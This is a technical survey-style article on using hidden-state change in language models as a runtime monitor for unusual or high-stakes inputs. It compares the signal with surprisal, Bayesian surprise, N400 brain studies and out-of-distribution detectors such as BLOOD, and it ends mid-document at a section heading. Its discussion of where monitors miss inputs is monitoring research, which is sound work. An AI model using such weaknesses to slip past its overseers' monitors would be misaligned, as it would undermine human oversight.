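# Hidden-state change as a runtime signal of novel or high-stakes inputs

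## What hidden-state change measures and how it differs from surprise

Hidden-state change is the amount by which a neural network's internal state moves while the network processes an input. A running network produces these states anyway, so measuring their movement takes very little extra computation, and researchers have studied whether it could serve as a warning signal on a deployed AI system. A large movement might mean that an input is unlike the training data, but it might also mean that the conversation has changed subject or that a new sentence has begun. Hidden-state change is also easy to confuse with surprise, which is defined in several ways that can lead to different rankings of the same inputs.

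### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector based on the tokens before it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six open models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 hidden states.

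In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so the difference between the states at two neighbouring layers is the later layer's output.

### Three kinds of change

The hidden state at token t and layer l is h(t, l). The size of a difference v between two states is usually measured by its Euclidean norm, ‖v‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) use this norm in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* to measure change across layers and across tokens. It can also measure change over a whole passage, which here starts just after token s and ends at token e.

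- Across-layer change: ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖
- Across-token change: ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖
- Before-and-after change: ‖h(e, l) − h(s, l)‖

These measures can give different results. A digression may move the hidden state far away and then back, which produces many large across-token steps but a small before-and-after change. Across-layer change is measured at a single token, so it reflects how much processing the layers did at that position, regardless of the state at the previous token.

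Some researchers measure the angle between two states instead of the length of the difference. Cosine distance is 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If u = (3, 4), moving to (6, 8) is a Euclidean change of 5 but a cosine distance of 0, because only the vector's length has changed. Moving from u to (4, 3) is a Euclidean change of about 1.4 and a cosine distance of 0.04. The choice of measure can therefore reverse which of two movements is larger, so results with one measure may not hold for the other.

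Measuring hidden-state change adds little computation. Subtracting, squaring and adding across 4,096 entries takes roughly 12,000 operations per token at each layer, or about 400,000 per token over 32 layers. A forward pass through a model with nine billion parameters takes about 18 billion operations per token, by the common rule of two per parameter, so the measurement adds around 0.002%. Measuring change across tokens also requires keeping the previous token's states in memory. The main requirements are access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model normally lack, and enough ordinary data to tell how much change is normal.

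### From a number to an alarm

A score becomes an alarm once someone picks a threshold and flags every input above it. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of inputs it should flag that it does flag. Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates, so recall means little without the false-positive rate beside it. Some papers fix one rate and report the other. FPR95, for example, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

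AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still fail when few false positives are allowed. If every target scores above 90% of ordinary inputs and below the remaining 10%, the AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches no targets.

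When targets are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. If 1,000 of a million inputs are targets, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 900 targets and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. A monitor on a busy system needs either a very low false-positive rate or a second check that uses few resources on whatever it flags.

None of these figures says what the targets are, and here the literature on hidden states runs three questions together.

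Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from predicting the model's errors. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to train the model or calibrate the detector. The label is relative to that data, so legal text is OOD for a model trained only on film subtitles. Unfamiliar inputs often cause errors, but a model can get a strange-looking puzzle right and a routine multiplication wrong. Furuya and Tanimura's AUROC figures measure how well hidden-state change separates correct from incorrect answers, so a high value would not be evidence that it detects novel inputs.

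How unusual a text is doesn't determine how much depends on the reply. A wrong answer to an ordinary question about the right dose of a common painkiller for a small child could do serious harm, while usually nothing depends on the reply to a page of random characters. The stakes may not even be in the input. A student revising for an exam and a parent about to give the medicine can type the same question. If nothing else in the conversation differs, the model goes through the same hidden states while reading both, so no function of those states can distinguish the two cases.

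### Definitions of surprise

Neuroscientists and statisticians have proposed many formulas for surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 and sorts them by how each depends on an agent's belief. "Belief" here means a probability distribution over possibilities and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

To compare the main candidates in one notation, let z be something the text does not state, such as its topic. Let b(z) be the belief about z before a token x arrives, and b′(z) the belief afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of x before it arrives, which is the sum over all z of b(z) × (probability of x under z). Bayes' rule then gives b′(z) = b(z) × (probability of x under z) / P(x). Let h and h′ be the hidden states before and after the token, y an observed outcome, ŷ the single best guess at y, and q the density of hidden states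 on ordinary data.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | −log₂ P(x) | the token with the forecast |
| Bayesian surprise | Σ b′(z) log₂ (b′(z)/b(z)) | the new belief with the old |
| Prediction error | ‖y − ŷ‖ | the outcome with one best guess |
| Low density | −log₂ q(h′) | the state with states on ordinary data |
| Hidden-state change | ‖h′ − h‖ | the new state with an earlier one |

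Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token over a text, so a perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Prediction error, the central quantity in predictive-coding theories of the brain, is sometimes equivalent to surprisal. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that when a token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the summed absolute error is 2 × (1 − P(x)), which ranks tokens exactly as surprisal does. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Information Surprise* that for continuous quantities, surprisal amounts to squared error under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) forecast. For a language model,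 prediction error therefore adds something to surprisal only when the model's internal representation is being predicted, rather than the next token.

Density measures how common a hidden state is in ordinary data, regardless of how far the state has just moved. A state can reach a region outside ordinary data through a series of small changes, or make a large change between two familiar regions. A common detector of this type is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance from the average by how much ordinary data varies in each direction. Miceli Barone, Birch and Sennrich (2021) built another in *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation*. They fixed a random network, trained a second network to copy its outputs on hidden states from the training text, and used the copying error as an out-of-distribution score, expecting the error to be larger on unfamiliar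 states. On a small recurrent model trained on Wikipedia text, the score averaged 0.024 on held-out text of the same kind and between 0.049 and 0.116 on eight other collections, including legal, medical and Reddit text.

Their second model, trained on the Penn Treebank, shows how both density and surprisal can fail. The Penn Treebank is a small standard corpus, and the model's vocabulary was limited, so the software replaced many words in the other collections with a single "unknown word" marker. Because that marker is easy to predict, perplexity was 68 on Penn Treebank text but only 35 on medical text, which made the medical text look more familiar. The OOD score was also misleading, since it was highest on Penn Treebank text. When the experimenters switched to word pieces, which need no such marker, perplexity rose to between 1,371 and 5,658 on the other collections, against 28 on the Penn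 Treebank. The OOD score recovered only partly, with small margins and one collection still scoring below the Penn Treebank. Before trusting any of these measures, it's worth checking how the system alters unfamiliar input before it reaches the model.

### Two tokens that reverse the ranking

A small calculation shows how much surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ. A text is equally likely to be about topic A or topic B.

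The first token has probability 0.01 under both A and B, so its overall probability is 0.01 and its surprisal is 6.64 bits. Because the token is equally likely under both topics, the belief stays at 50–50 and the Bayesian surprise is 0 bits.

The second token has probability 0.4 under A and 0.004 under B. Its overall probability is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.004, or 0.202, which gives a surprisal of 2.31 bits. By Bayes' rule, the probability of topic A is now 0.2/0.202, about 0.99. The Bayesian surprise is 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5), or 0.92 bits.

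So the token with the higher surprisal changes the belief less. Wang and colleagues give the everyday example of a dart landing on a board where every spot is equally likely. Each exact outcome is very improbable, but nobody learns anything from it.

The distance between beliefs in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which changes if the two beliefs are swapped. Wang and colleagues measure from new to old, as above, while Modirshanechi and colleagues measure from old to new, which gives the second token a Bayesian surprise of 2.34 bits. The two tokens rank the same either way, but Bayesian surprise figures from different papers may not be comparable.

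The example seems to clash with a well-known theorem. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) recounts, the psycholinguist Roger Levy showed in 2008 that surprisal equals the KL divergence between new and old beliefs about the latent structure of a sentence. The two fit together once one asks what the belief is about. With the new-to-old convention, a line of algebra gives

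Bayesian surprise = surprisal − the average surprisal the token would have had if z were known,

where the average uses the new belief. Levy's structures include the words themselves, so knowing the structure leaves no surprisal over and the two quantities are equal. Knowing the topic leaves plenty. For the second token the remainder is 1.39 bits, and 2.31 − 1.39 = 0.92. For the first it is the full 6.64.

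Surprisal is therefore an upper bound on this form of Bayesian surprise. A highly predictable token can't change the belief much, but an unpredictable one might. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) describes surprisal as a "causal bottleneck" for a related reason. Surprisal combines updates about grammar, topic and everything else into one number, so you can't tell from it which of them occurred. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so in principle its change could show what kind of update took place, but taking the norm of that change discards most of this information.

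### When a change of state is a change of belief

The argument for interpreting hidden-state change as Bayesian surprise starts from the premise that a model needs a running estimate of things it can't observe, such as the topic, the speaker, and the grammar so far, to predict the next word well. If the hidden state encodes that estimate, a token that revises the estimate must change the state.

The first half of this has good support in artificial settings. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These models move at random among a few hidden states and emit tokens, so one can calculate the ideal belief about the current hidden state after every token. In one experiment, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Linear regression recovered this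 pattern from the network's internal states, each a list of 64 numbers, but failed to recover it when the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which internal state.

A second experiment tested whether the hidden states encode only the next-token forecast. It used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same forecast. Distances between the encoded beliefs matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. This is probably the best evidence that hidden states can move in ways that do not show up in next-token probabilities.

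Balcells and colleagues extended the finding to full-size language models that had never trained on such data. They prompted six models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and recovered the beliefs by linear regression, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the encoded belief with an unrelated one, the models' predictions got substantially worse, so the models use the encoded beliefs to predict.

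That does not yet show that ‖h′ − h‖ measures Bayesian surprise. The norm measures it only if distance in state space tracks distance between beliefs, and this can fail in several ways.

Most of a hidden state may encode things other than the model's beliefs. In the fractal experiment, the belief occupied only two of 64 dimensions, and the distances matched well only after a regression had picked out the relevant directions. The plain norm counts all 64. For the process with 36 beliefs, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the states of all layers. Building such a projection requires already knowing what the belief is about, and the designers of a monitor for unforeseen inputs by definition lack that knowledge.

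Straight-line distance also differs from divergence even when the encoding is perfect. Suppose the state records the probability of topic A on a linear scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.26 move the state equally far, but the Bayesian surprise is 0.19 bits for the first and 0.91 bits for the second.

The scale may also be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and found that states for different averages lie along a curve. When they pushed a state in a straight line from "average 300" towards "average 700", the model's predictions at the halfway point spread out much too widely, which suggests the line passes through states that encode something else. They also switched the true average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted average adjusted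 quickly, but its predicted spread jumped and took about 300 more tokens to settle. Such a slow revision is split over many across-token steps, so I expect before-and-after change to capture it better than any single step.

The results may also differ for natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves open whether anything similar exists for variables such as discourse mode or syntactic role. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the artificial process in the original experiments determines the whole toy language.

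Even if every condition held and hidden-state change were exactly Bayesian surprise, it could still miss novel inputs. The token that is improbable under both topics would produce no change, even though fitting none of the available hypotheses is a fair description of novelty. The change would come instead from the token that settles the topic, which is ordinary informative text. Wang and colleagues add that Bayesian surprise shrinks as evidence accumulates, because one odd observation barely shifts a firm belief. A monitor based on it could therefore miss a strange input late in a long conversation.

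Bayes factor surprise, another formula in Modirshanechi and colleagues' taxonomy, comes closer to measuring whether the source has changed. It divides the probability of the token under a reset belief by its probability under the current belief. If the belief in topic A has reached 0.99 and a token has probability 0.004 under A and 0.4 under B, the ratio is about 25, a strong hint of a switch to B. For the token with probability 0.01 under both topics, the ratio is 1. This measure, too, can detect switches among known possibilities but not a possibility that was never on the list.

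### Ordinary causes of large change

Even without any of this theory, a monitor has to cope with large movements that happen in perfectly normal text.

The most obvious cause is that the words themselves differ. At the embedding layer, where the model turns tokens into vectors, the state depends on the token's identity, so Furuya and Tanimura exclude that layer from their across-token measure. Using deeper layers reduces the influence of word identity but doesn't remove it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form from the hidden states of 25 models. In English, the accuracy of linear classifiers began between 0.8 and 1.0 in early layers and declined with depth, though large models kept more of the information in their later layers. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) split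 hidden states into features and found that most last only briefly, while a small number persist over many tokens and carry context such as the current subject. The raw difference between neighbouring tokens' hidden states combines changes in both kinds of feature.

Sentence endings also cause large hidden-state changes. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through Qwen3-4B and aligned the measurements at sentence boundaries. Both surprisal and the cosine distance between consecutive states peaked immediately after the boundary. A threshold applied to individual tokens would therefore tend to flag the starts of sentences.

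Changes of topic have the same effect on a larger scale, reliably enough that engineers use it to divide text by topic. *Unsupervised Topic Segmentation of Meetings with BERT Embeddings* (Solbiati, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) divides meeting transcripts into blocks, computes a vector for each from a model's hidden states, and places a topic boundary wherever the similarity between neighbouring blocks falls well below the meeting's average. On one collection of meetings, this method had a segmentation error of 0.331, compared with 0.391 for an older method that counts words. One of the transcripts moves from planning the next meeting to asking whether the building has a cafeteria. The state of the conversation really does change there, but the change doesn't call for an alarm. Surprisal has the same problem, since an earlier method described in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language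 Models* (2026) finds topic boundaries at peaks in average surprisal.

A few enormous entries can also dominate the measurement. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and largely the same for every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which they stay stable. Across-layer change at that token should therefore spike sharply at the same layer whatever the prompt. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One entry that moves by 8,000 adds 64 million to the squared norm, while a thousand entries that each move by 10 add a total of 100,000.

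Using cosine distance does not stop a few dimensions from dominating the measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four older models and found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions dominated both cosine and Euclidean measures in the later layers. In XLNet's final layer, similarities computed without one of the 768 dimensions explained under 3% of the variation in the original similarities. The rogue dimensions tracked token position and punctuation, and they were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' predictions. A simple remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over ordinary text. This brought similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

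A token's position can itself affect how much the hidden state changes. In Miceli Barone and colleagues' recurrent models, the norm of the state starts small and grows over the first tokens of a sequence, so early change partly reflects that the text has just begun. A fair comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would match them for length and position, and preferably end both on the same token.

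## Brain responses to words: hidden-state change compared with surprisal

Psycholinguists use the brain's response to each word of a text as an external test of whether hidden-state change carries information that surprisal lacks. They compute both measures from neural networks that process the same text, then check whether each one helps predict the brain's response after accounting for the other.

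### The N400 and the sentence gestalt model

The N400 is a negative voltage that scalp electrodes record about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word fits its context badly, so "dog" produces a larger N400 than "sugar" after "I take my coffee with cream and". It also tends to shrink over the course of a sentence, and is smaller for a word the reader has just seen.

Researchers still disagree about whether the N400 reflects how improbable a word was, which is what surprisal measures, or how much the word changes the reader's representation of the sentence's meaning. Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, compared the two accounts directly, using hidden-state change as a proxy for the change in the reader's representation.

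Their hidden states come from a sentence gestalt model, a recurrent network that takes in one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward from each word to the next. In training, the network has to answer questions about the event that a sentence describes. For "The boy opened the door", it must identify the agent (the boy), the action (opening) and the thing acted on (the door). It must answer every question after every word, even after the opening "The", so it can reduce its errors only by predicting parts of the event that the sentence hasn't reached yet. Its hidden layer, called the sentence gestalt, comes to encode whatever supports those predictions. After training, the network processes words without the question-answering part.

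The "semantic update" at word t is the average absolute change across the n entries of that layer:

SU(t) = (1/n) × Σ |hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(t−1)|

*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) describes the theory in the same terms, with the N400 as the magnitude of change in a vector that represents meaning. Semantic update is across-token change measured with absolute differences instead of the Euclidean norm, so it gives more weight to small changes spread over many entries. If 100 entries each change by 0.05, the absolute differences add up to 5, while the Euclidean norm is 0.5. If a single entry changes by 1, both measures equal 1. The two measures therefore disagree about which change is larger.

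If the earlier state already represented what the word would add to the event, the state barely changes. In this sense, semantic update is a prediction error about meaning, similar to Bayesian surprise.

### Sixteen effects in an artificial language

Rabovsky and two colleagues had tried the idea on a small scale in 2018, with a network that learned an artificial language about simple events. Lopopolo and Rabovsky write that the network's semantic update reproduced 16 known N400 effects, including the effects of badly fitting words, rare words, repetition and position in the sentence.

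Readers show only a small N400 to a sentence such as "Every morning at breakfast, the eggs would only eat", even though the event is absurd. The network's semantic update was small too, and when the experimenters probed the network, its output still favoured the eggs as the thing eaten. But in a next-word network trained on the same artificial language, surprisal was at least as high for the egg sentence as for plainly incongruous ones. Scrambled word order also raised surprisal without raising semantic update. These results support semantic update as a theory of the N400, but they suggest that it would be a poor way to detect strange inputs, because an absurd statement made of familiar parts hardly changed the hidden state.

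The result may depend on the layer. Harm Brouwer and colleagues built a network with one layer for retrieving word meanings and another for integrating them into an interpretation of the sentence. On sentences like the one about eggs, the retrieval layer changed little and the integration layer changed a lot, so a monitor that watched only the retrieval layer would have missed the anomaly. Brouwer's group links the change in the integration layer to a later brain response, the P600. Lopopolo and Rabovsky dispute that link, partly because larger semantic updates in their data went with more negative voltages even after 500 milliseconds, whereas the P600 is positive.

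Another of the 16 simulations is relevant to whether a change of state measures a change of belief. As training went on, the gap in semantic update between fitting and unfitting words first grew and then shrank. While it shrank, the gap in the network's explicit answers kept growing. The connections from the hidden layer to the answers had strengthened, so a smaller change in the hidden state produced a larger change in the output. An alarm threshold set on one version of a model could therefore be wrong for the next version, even if both respond to the same inputs in the same way.

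All of these matches were qualitative, because the network had been trained only on its toy language and could not process the sentences volunteers had read in the laboratory.

### The test on natural sentences

Lopopolo and Rabovsky removed that limitation by training a larger version, with 1,200 entries in its hidden layer, on about 8 million tokens of English. Software had labelled who did what to whom in each sentence. To measure surprisal, they trained a next-word model on the same text, with a recurrent layer of the same type and size, so the two networks differed mainly in their task.

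The brain recordings came from an existing dataset in which 24 people read 205 sentences (1,931 words) from little-known novels, one word at a time. The N400 for each person and word was the average voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared, over electrodes at the centre and back of the head.

The two predictors were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, so they shared less than 3% of their variance (0.16²).

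The researchers then fitted linear mixed-effects models, a form of regression that allows for differences between people and between words. Each regression also included the voltage just before the word. The table gives each predictor's coefficient, with its t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) in brackets. T-values above about 2 conventionally count as significant.

| Predictors in the regression | Semantic update | Surprisal | Next-word model's own update |
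| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic update only | 0.21 (6.36) | | |
| Surprisal only | | 0.15 (2.79) | |
| Semantic update and surprisal | 0.21 (6.11) | 0.16 (2.96) | |
| Surprisal and own update | | 0.17 (3.20) | 0.10 (2.94) |
| Semantic update and own update | 0.20 (6.19) | | 0.04 (0.99) |

Neither coefficient shrank when both predictors were in the same regression, so each explains some variation in the N400 that the other doesn't. Adding either predictor to a regression with the other also lowered the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra predictors and is lower for better models. Adding semantic update lowered the AIC by 23, while adding surprisal lowered it by only 6.

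The sentence gestalt model's training targets don't explain the result. They were word vectors derived from a much larger body of text, a possible advantage that the next-word model never had. When another version was trained to predict the identity of the words instead, the coefficient for semantic update rose to 0.27, and adding semantic update to surprisal now lowered the AIC by 39.

A second, stronger objection is that the regressions did not control for word frequency or position in the sentence. Lopopolo and Rabovsky argue that a theory of the N400 should explain the influence of both, so controlling for them would remove what the theory is meant to explain. That is reasonable for a theory of the brain, but a monitor could get word frequency from a lookup table and position from a counter, without access to hidden states. The study doesn't show how much semantic update would add to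 those two measures.

The t-values are also weak evidence about the brain response to any single word. With 24 readers and 1,931 words, there are up to about 46,000 responses, and even a weak relationship can be highly significant in a sample that large.

### When the hidden states come from a next-word model

The last column of the table is the most relevant to monitoring deployed language models, because they learn mainly by predicting the next token. For this column, the researchers computed the same kind of update from the hidden layer of their next-word model. This update helped predict brain responses beyond that model's surprisal, with a coefficient of 0.10, which is direct evidence that hidden-state change can carry information missing from the same network's output probabilities. But its contribution was about half that of semantic update, and it was no longer significant once semantic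 update was in the regression. In a separate analysis of each electrode and time window, it had no significant effect anywhere after correction for multiple tests.

So the usefulness of hidden-state change depended on what the network had learned to represent. The correlation of 0.16 may also depend on the networks used, because it relates the hidden states of one network to the surprisal of another. The two measures could be more closely related when both come from one language model.

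Lindborg and Rabovsky had earlier tested the approach on GPT-2, a full-size language model, in *Meaning in brains and machines* (2021). Across one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, changes in GPT-2's internal state matched several N400 effects but could not account for all of them. This may be partly because GPT-2 is a transformer rather than a recurrent network. A recurrent network revises one running state, so the difference between two steps is a revision of that state. Because a transformer starts afresh from each new token, the difference between neighbouring states also reflects the difference between the words.

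### The case for surprisal

Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, argue that surprisal from a strong enough model explains far more of the N400 than critics of surprisal accept. They recorded 50 people reading 125 sentence openings, each with four endings. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" was followed by "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened".

The middle two endings test whether word prediction alone can explain the N400. Other volunteers, asked to complete the sentences, supplied words like "incorrect" and "lonely" equally rarely, about 2.3% of the time, and raters found both kinds equally plausible. Yet the N400 is smaller for "incorrect", which is close in meaning to the expected "wrong". Surprisal from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, also differed between the two kinds of ending, so the smaller N400 may not be evidence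 for a process that works on meaning rather than word probabilities.

Among the continuous measures, GPT-3's surprisal was the best single predictor of the N400. Adding it to a baseline regression improved the fit more (χ² = 126.6) than adding human ratings of plausibility (114.5) or the share of volunteers who supplied the word (31.6). Once surprisal was in the regression, neither plausibility nor similarity of meaning between the last word and the rest of the sentence significantly improved the fit.

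These results do not contradict the finding about semantic update, because Michaelov and colleagues didn't test hidden-state change. Their similarity measures used fixed word vectors, which stay the same whatever the sentence. But the study does expose a weakness in the evidence for semantic update. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, while the next-word model that Lopopolo and Rabovsky used learned from 8 million. A better language model's surprisal might already include some of the information that semantic update added. Lopopolo and Rabovsky also compared semantic update with surprisal from GPT-2, but treated that comparison as secondary because GPT-2 is much larger and was trained on much more text. Their matched design isolates the effect of the training task, but it compares semantic update with surprisal from a weak language model.

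*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether language models that predict words better also predict human reading times better. It also reports that surprisal tends to underestimate how hard people find syntactically complex sentences. It recommends that experimenters control for predictability before they credit an effect to another cause.

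### What each measure tracks in stories

More recent evidence comes from a single modern language model. Besides the peaks after sentence boundaries, He and colleagues examined what surprisal and the cosine update (the cosine distance between successive states) each follow from word to word in Qwen3-4B. They scored every word of their English stories for three kinds of processing cost:

- Memory cost is the number of grammatical links still open after the word. In "John, who wears a suit, talked to Mary", the link from "John" stays open until "talked".
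- Integration cost is the distance that links span when they close at the word, counted in intervening nouns and verbs.
- Semantic mismatch is the cosine distance between the word's fixed vector and the average vector of the four words before it.

Surprisal was most strongly associated with semantic mismatch and more weakly with the two grammatical costs. The cosine update was associated with all three, which fits the argument that a hidden state carries grammatical information that next-token probability only partly reflects. Whether a word ended a sentence added little to the prediction of either measure beyond these costs.

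The evidence is only suggestive. The regressions relate each measure to processing effort but not to the other measure, so they don't show how much the update varies independently of surprisal. There were no brain recordings, and the stories were all in English. The researchers also standardized every dimension of the hidden states over a whole story before measuring change. A live monitor can't do that during a conversation, so it would have to use averages from earlier text.

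### From reading to detection

The two signals are partly distinct, which is useful for a monitor because their errors can differ. If each signal flagged 5% of ordinary words and their false alarms were independent, requiring both would flag only 0.25% of ordinary words, and accepting either would flag 9.75%. Real false alarms would overlap more, since both measures rise at the start of a sentence. Requiring both would also miss some inputs the monitor is supposed to catch, because the signals don't always rise together. In the egg sentence, surprisal was high but semantic update was not.

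None of these experiments tested whether hidden-state change can detect novel or high-stakes inputs. The sentences in the main study came from published novels and contained no deliberate violations of meaning, so all the variation in semantic update that predicted the N400 was variation within ordinary text, which should not trigger an alarm. The N400 doesn't measure stakes either, since a large response to "dog" in a sentence about coffee doesn't mean that anything depends on the sentence. Hidden-state change would be worth using alongside surprisal if it raised recall at a fixed false-positive rate on inputs independently labelled as novel or risky.

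## Unfamiliar images, texts and maths problems: change from layer to layer

The N400 studies measured hidden-state change within ordinary text. A more direct test of a warning signal is to give a network inputs known to be out-of-distribution and see whether its hidden states change differently. Researchers have done this with images, short texts and maths problems, mostly by scoring the path each input's hidden state takes through the layers. In the largest of these tests, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (*Representation Trajectories Matters*, 2026) ran 38 image networks on five standard benchmarks.

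Many OOD detectors use only the final hidden state on that path, measuring how far it lies from ordinary data. Scoring the whole path is worth the extra work only if it separates inputs that the final state alone does not.

### How paths can differ when their end points coincide

In a network with three layers and hidden states of two entries, an ordinary input might pass through the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0). An unfamiliar input might pass through (4, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 0). Both can end in the same state because the last layer may discard the information that distinguished them.

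A detector that uses only the final state can't separate these inputs, since both end at (4, 0). The amount of movement doesn't separate them either, because the hidden state takes two steps of length 2 for each input.

Suppose that, on ordinary data, each layer adds about 2 to the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. From (4, 4), this rule predicts (6, 4), but the unfamiliar input's hidden state becomes (4, 2). From (4, 2), the rule predicts (6, 2), but the hidden state becomes (4, 0). Both predictions are off by 2 in each entry, which gives four squared errors of 4. If the typical squared error on ordinary inputs is 0.25 per entry, each of the four counts as 4/0.25 = 16, for a total of 64. The average total for ordinary inputs is 4.

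De la Jara and colleagues give the general form of the argument. If D is the KL divergence between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, then

D(whole path) = D(end point) + average D(earlier states, given the end point)

The last term is never negative, so the best possible detector does at least as well with the path as with the end point alone. The term is zero if every layer is reversible. Even when the term is positive, a real detector fitted on limited data may not find the extra information.

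The path also creates no information, because a layer's complete state determines everything after it. Any difference between two inputs late in the network was therefore already present earlier. In the example, (4, 4) differs from (0, 0) at the first layer, and a density-based detector there might have caught it. But practical detectors record only one summary vector per layer. The next summary also depends on parts of the state that the current one leaves out, so two inputs with similar summaries at one layer can still separate at the next.

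### BLOOD: smoothness instead of movement

An early path-based detector did not measure movement at all. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed that training makes the transitions between layers smooth for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. A transition is smooth if a tiny change in the state at one layer produces only a small change at the next. Their method, BLOOD, adds up the squared derivatives of the function f that turns the state h at one layer into the state at the next:

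φ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂hⱼ)²

This differs from the length of the step. A layer that added the same large vector to every state would move them all a long way without making the transition less smooth.

With 768 entries per state, the sum has about 590,000 terms. BLOOD estimates it by drawing 50 pairs of random vectors v and w and averaging (wᵀJv)², where J is the matrix of derivatives. BLOOD needs the model's weights but no ordinary data, which is useful for the many public models whose training data is not public.

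For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned two 12-layer language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text-classification tasks, such as sorting patents by field or film reviews by sentiment. The unfamiliar texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection of English. Smoothness at the last transition separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.99. Smoothness was significantly better than the standard baseline, the probability of the model's top answer, in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. But smoothness did worse than Mahalanobis distance, which does need training data, in 15 of the 16.

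Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate vary even more. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary texts, BLOOD caught 96% of unfamiliar texts with an ELECTRA model trained to classify questions, but only 16% with a RoBERTa model trained to classify newsgroup posts.

Much of this variation comes from the task the model had learned. When the researchers kept only two of the nine patent categories, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.97 to 0.72, while the baseline's rose from 0.79 to 0.93. They suggest that learning a hard task can make the transitions between layers less smooth for unfamiliar text, which widens the gap from familiar text, while learning an easy task barely changes them. If so, the score depends partly on how much training changed the model, which is another reason to reset alarm thresholds after retraining.

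BLOOD also did poorly on subtler novelty. Its AUROC was about 0.62 for both models when half of the newsgroup topics served as ordinary data and the other half as unfamiliar data. On images, the last-transition score worked well with a vision transformer (AUROC 0.89 to 0.996) but was at or below chance with two convolutional networks. In one case the AUROC was 0.14, so the unfamiliar images usually had the *smoother* transition. Averaging over all layers raised the convolutional networks' results to between 0.78 and 0.87, so users have to choose the layers to suit the architecture.

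De la Jara and colleagues cite BLOOD as a forerunner but did not run it. BLOOD is probably now useful only for models that come without any ordinary data. Where such data exists, Mahalanobis distance is the stronger starting point, and the 2026 study builds on an improved version of it.

### The TV score: maths problems with the same answer

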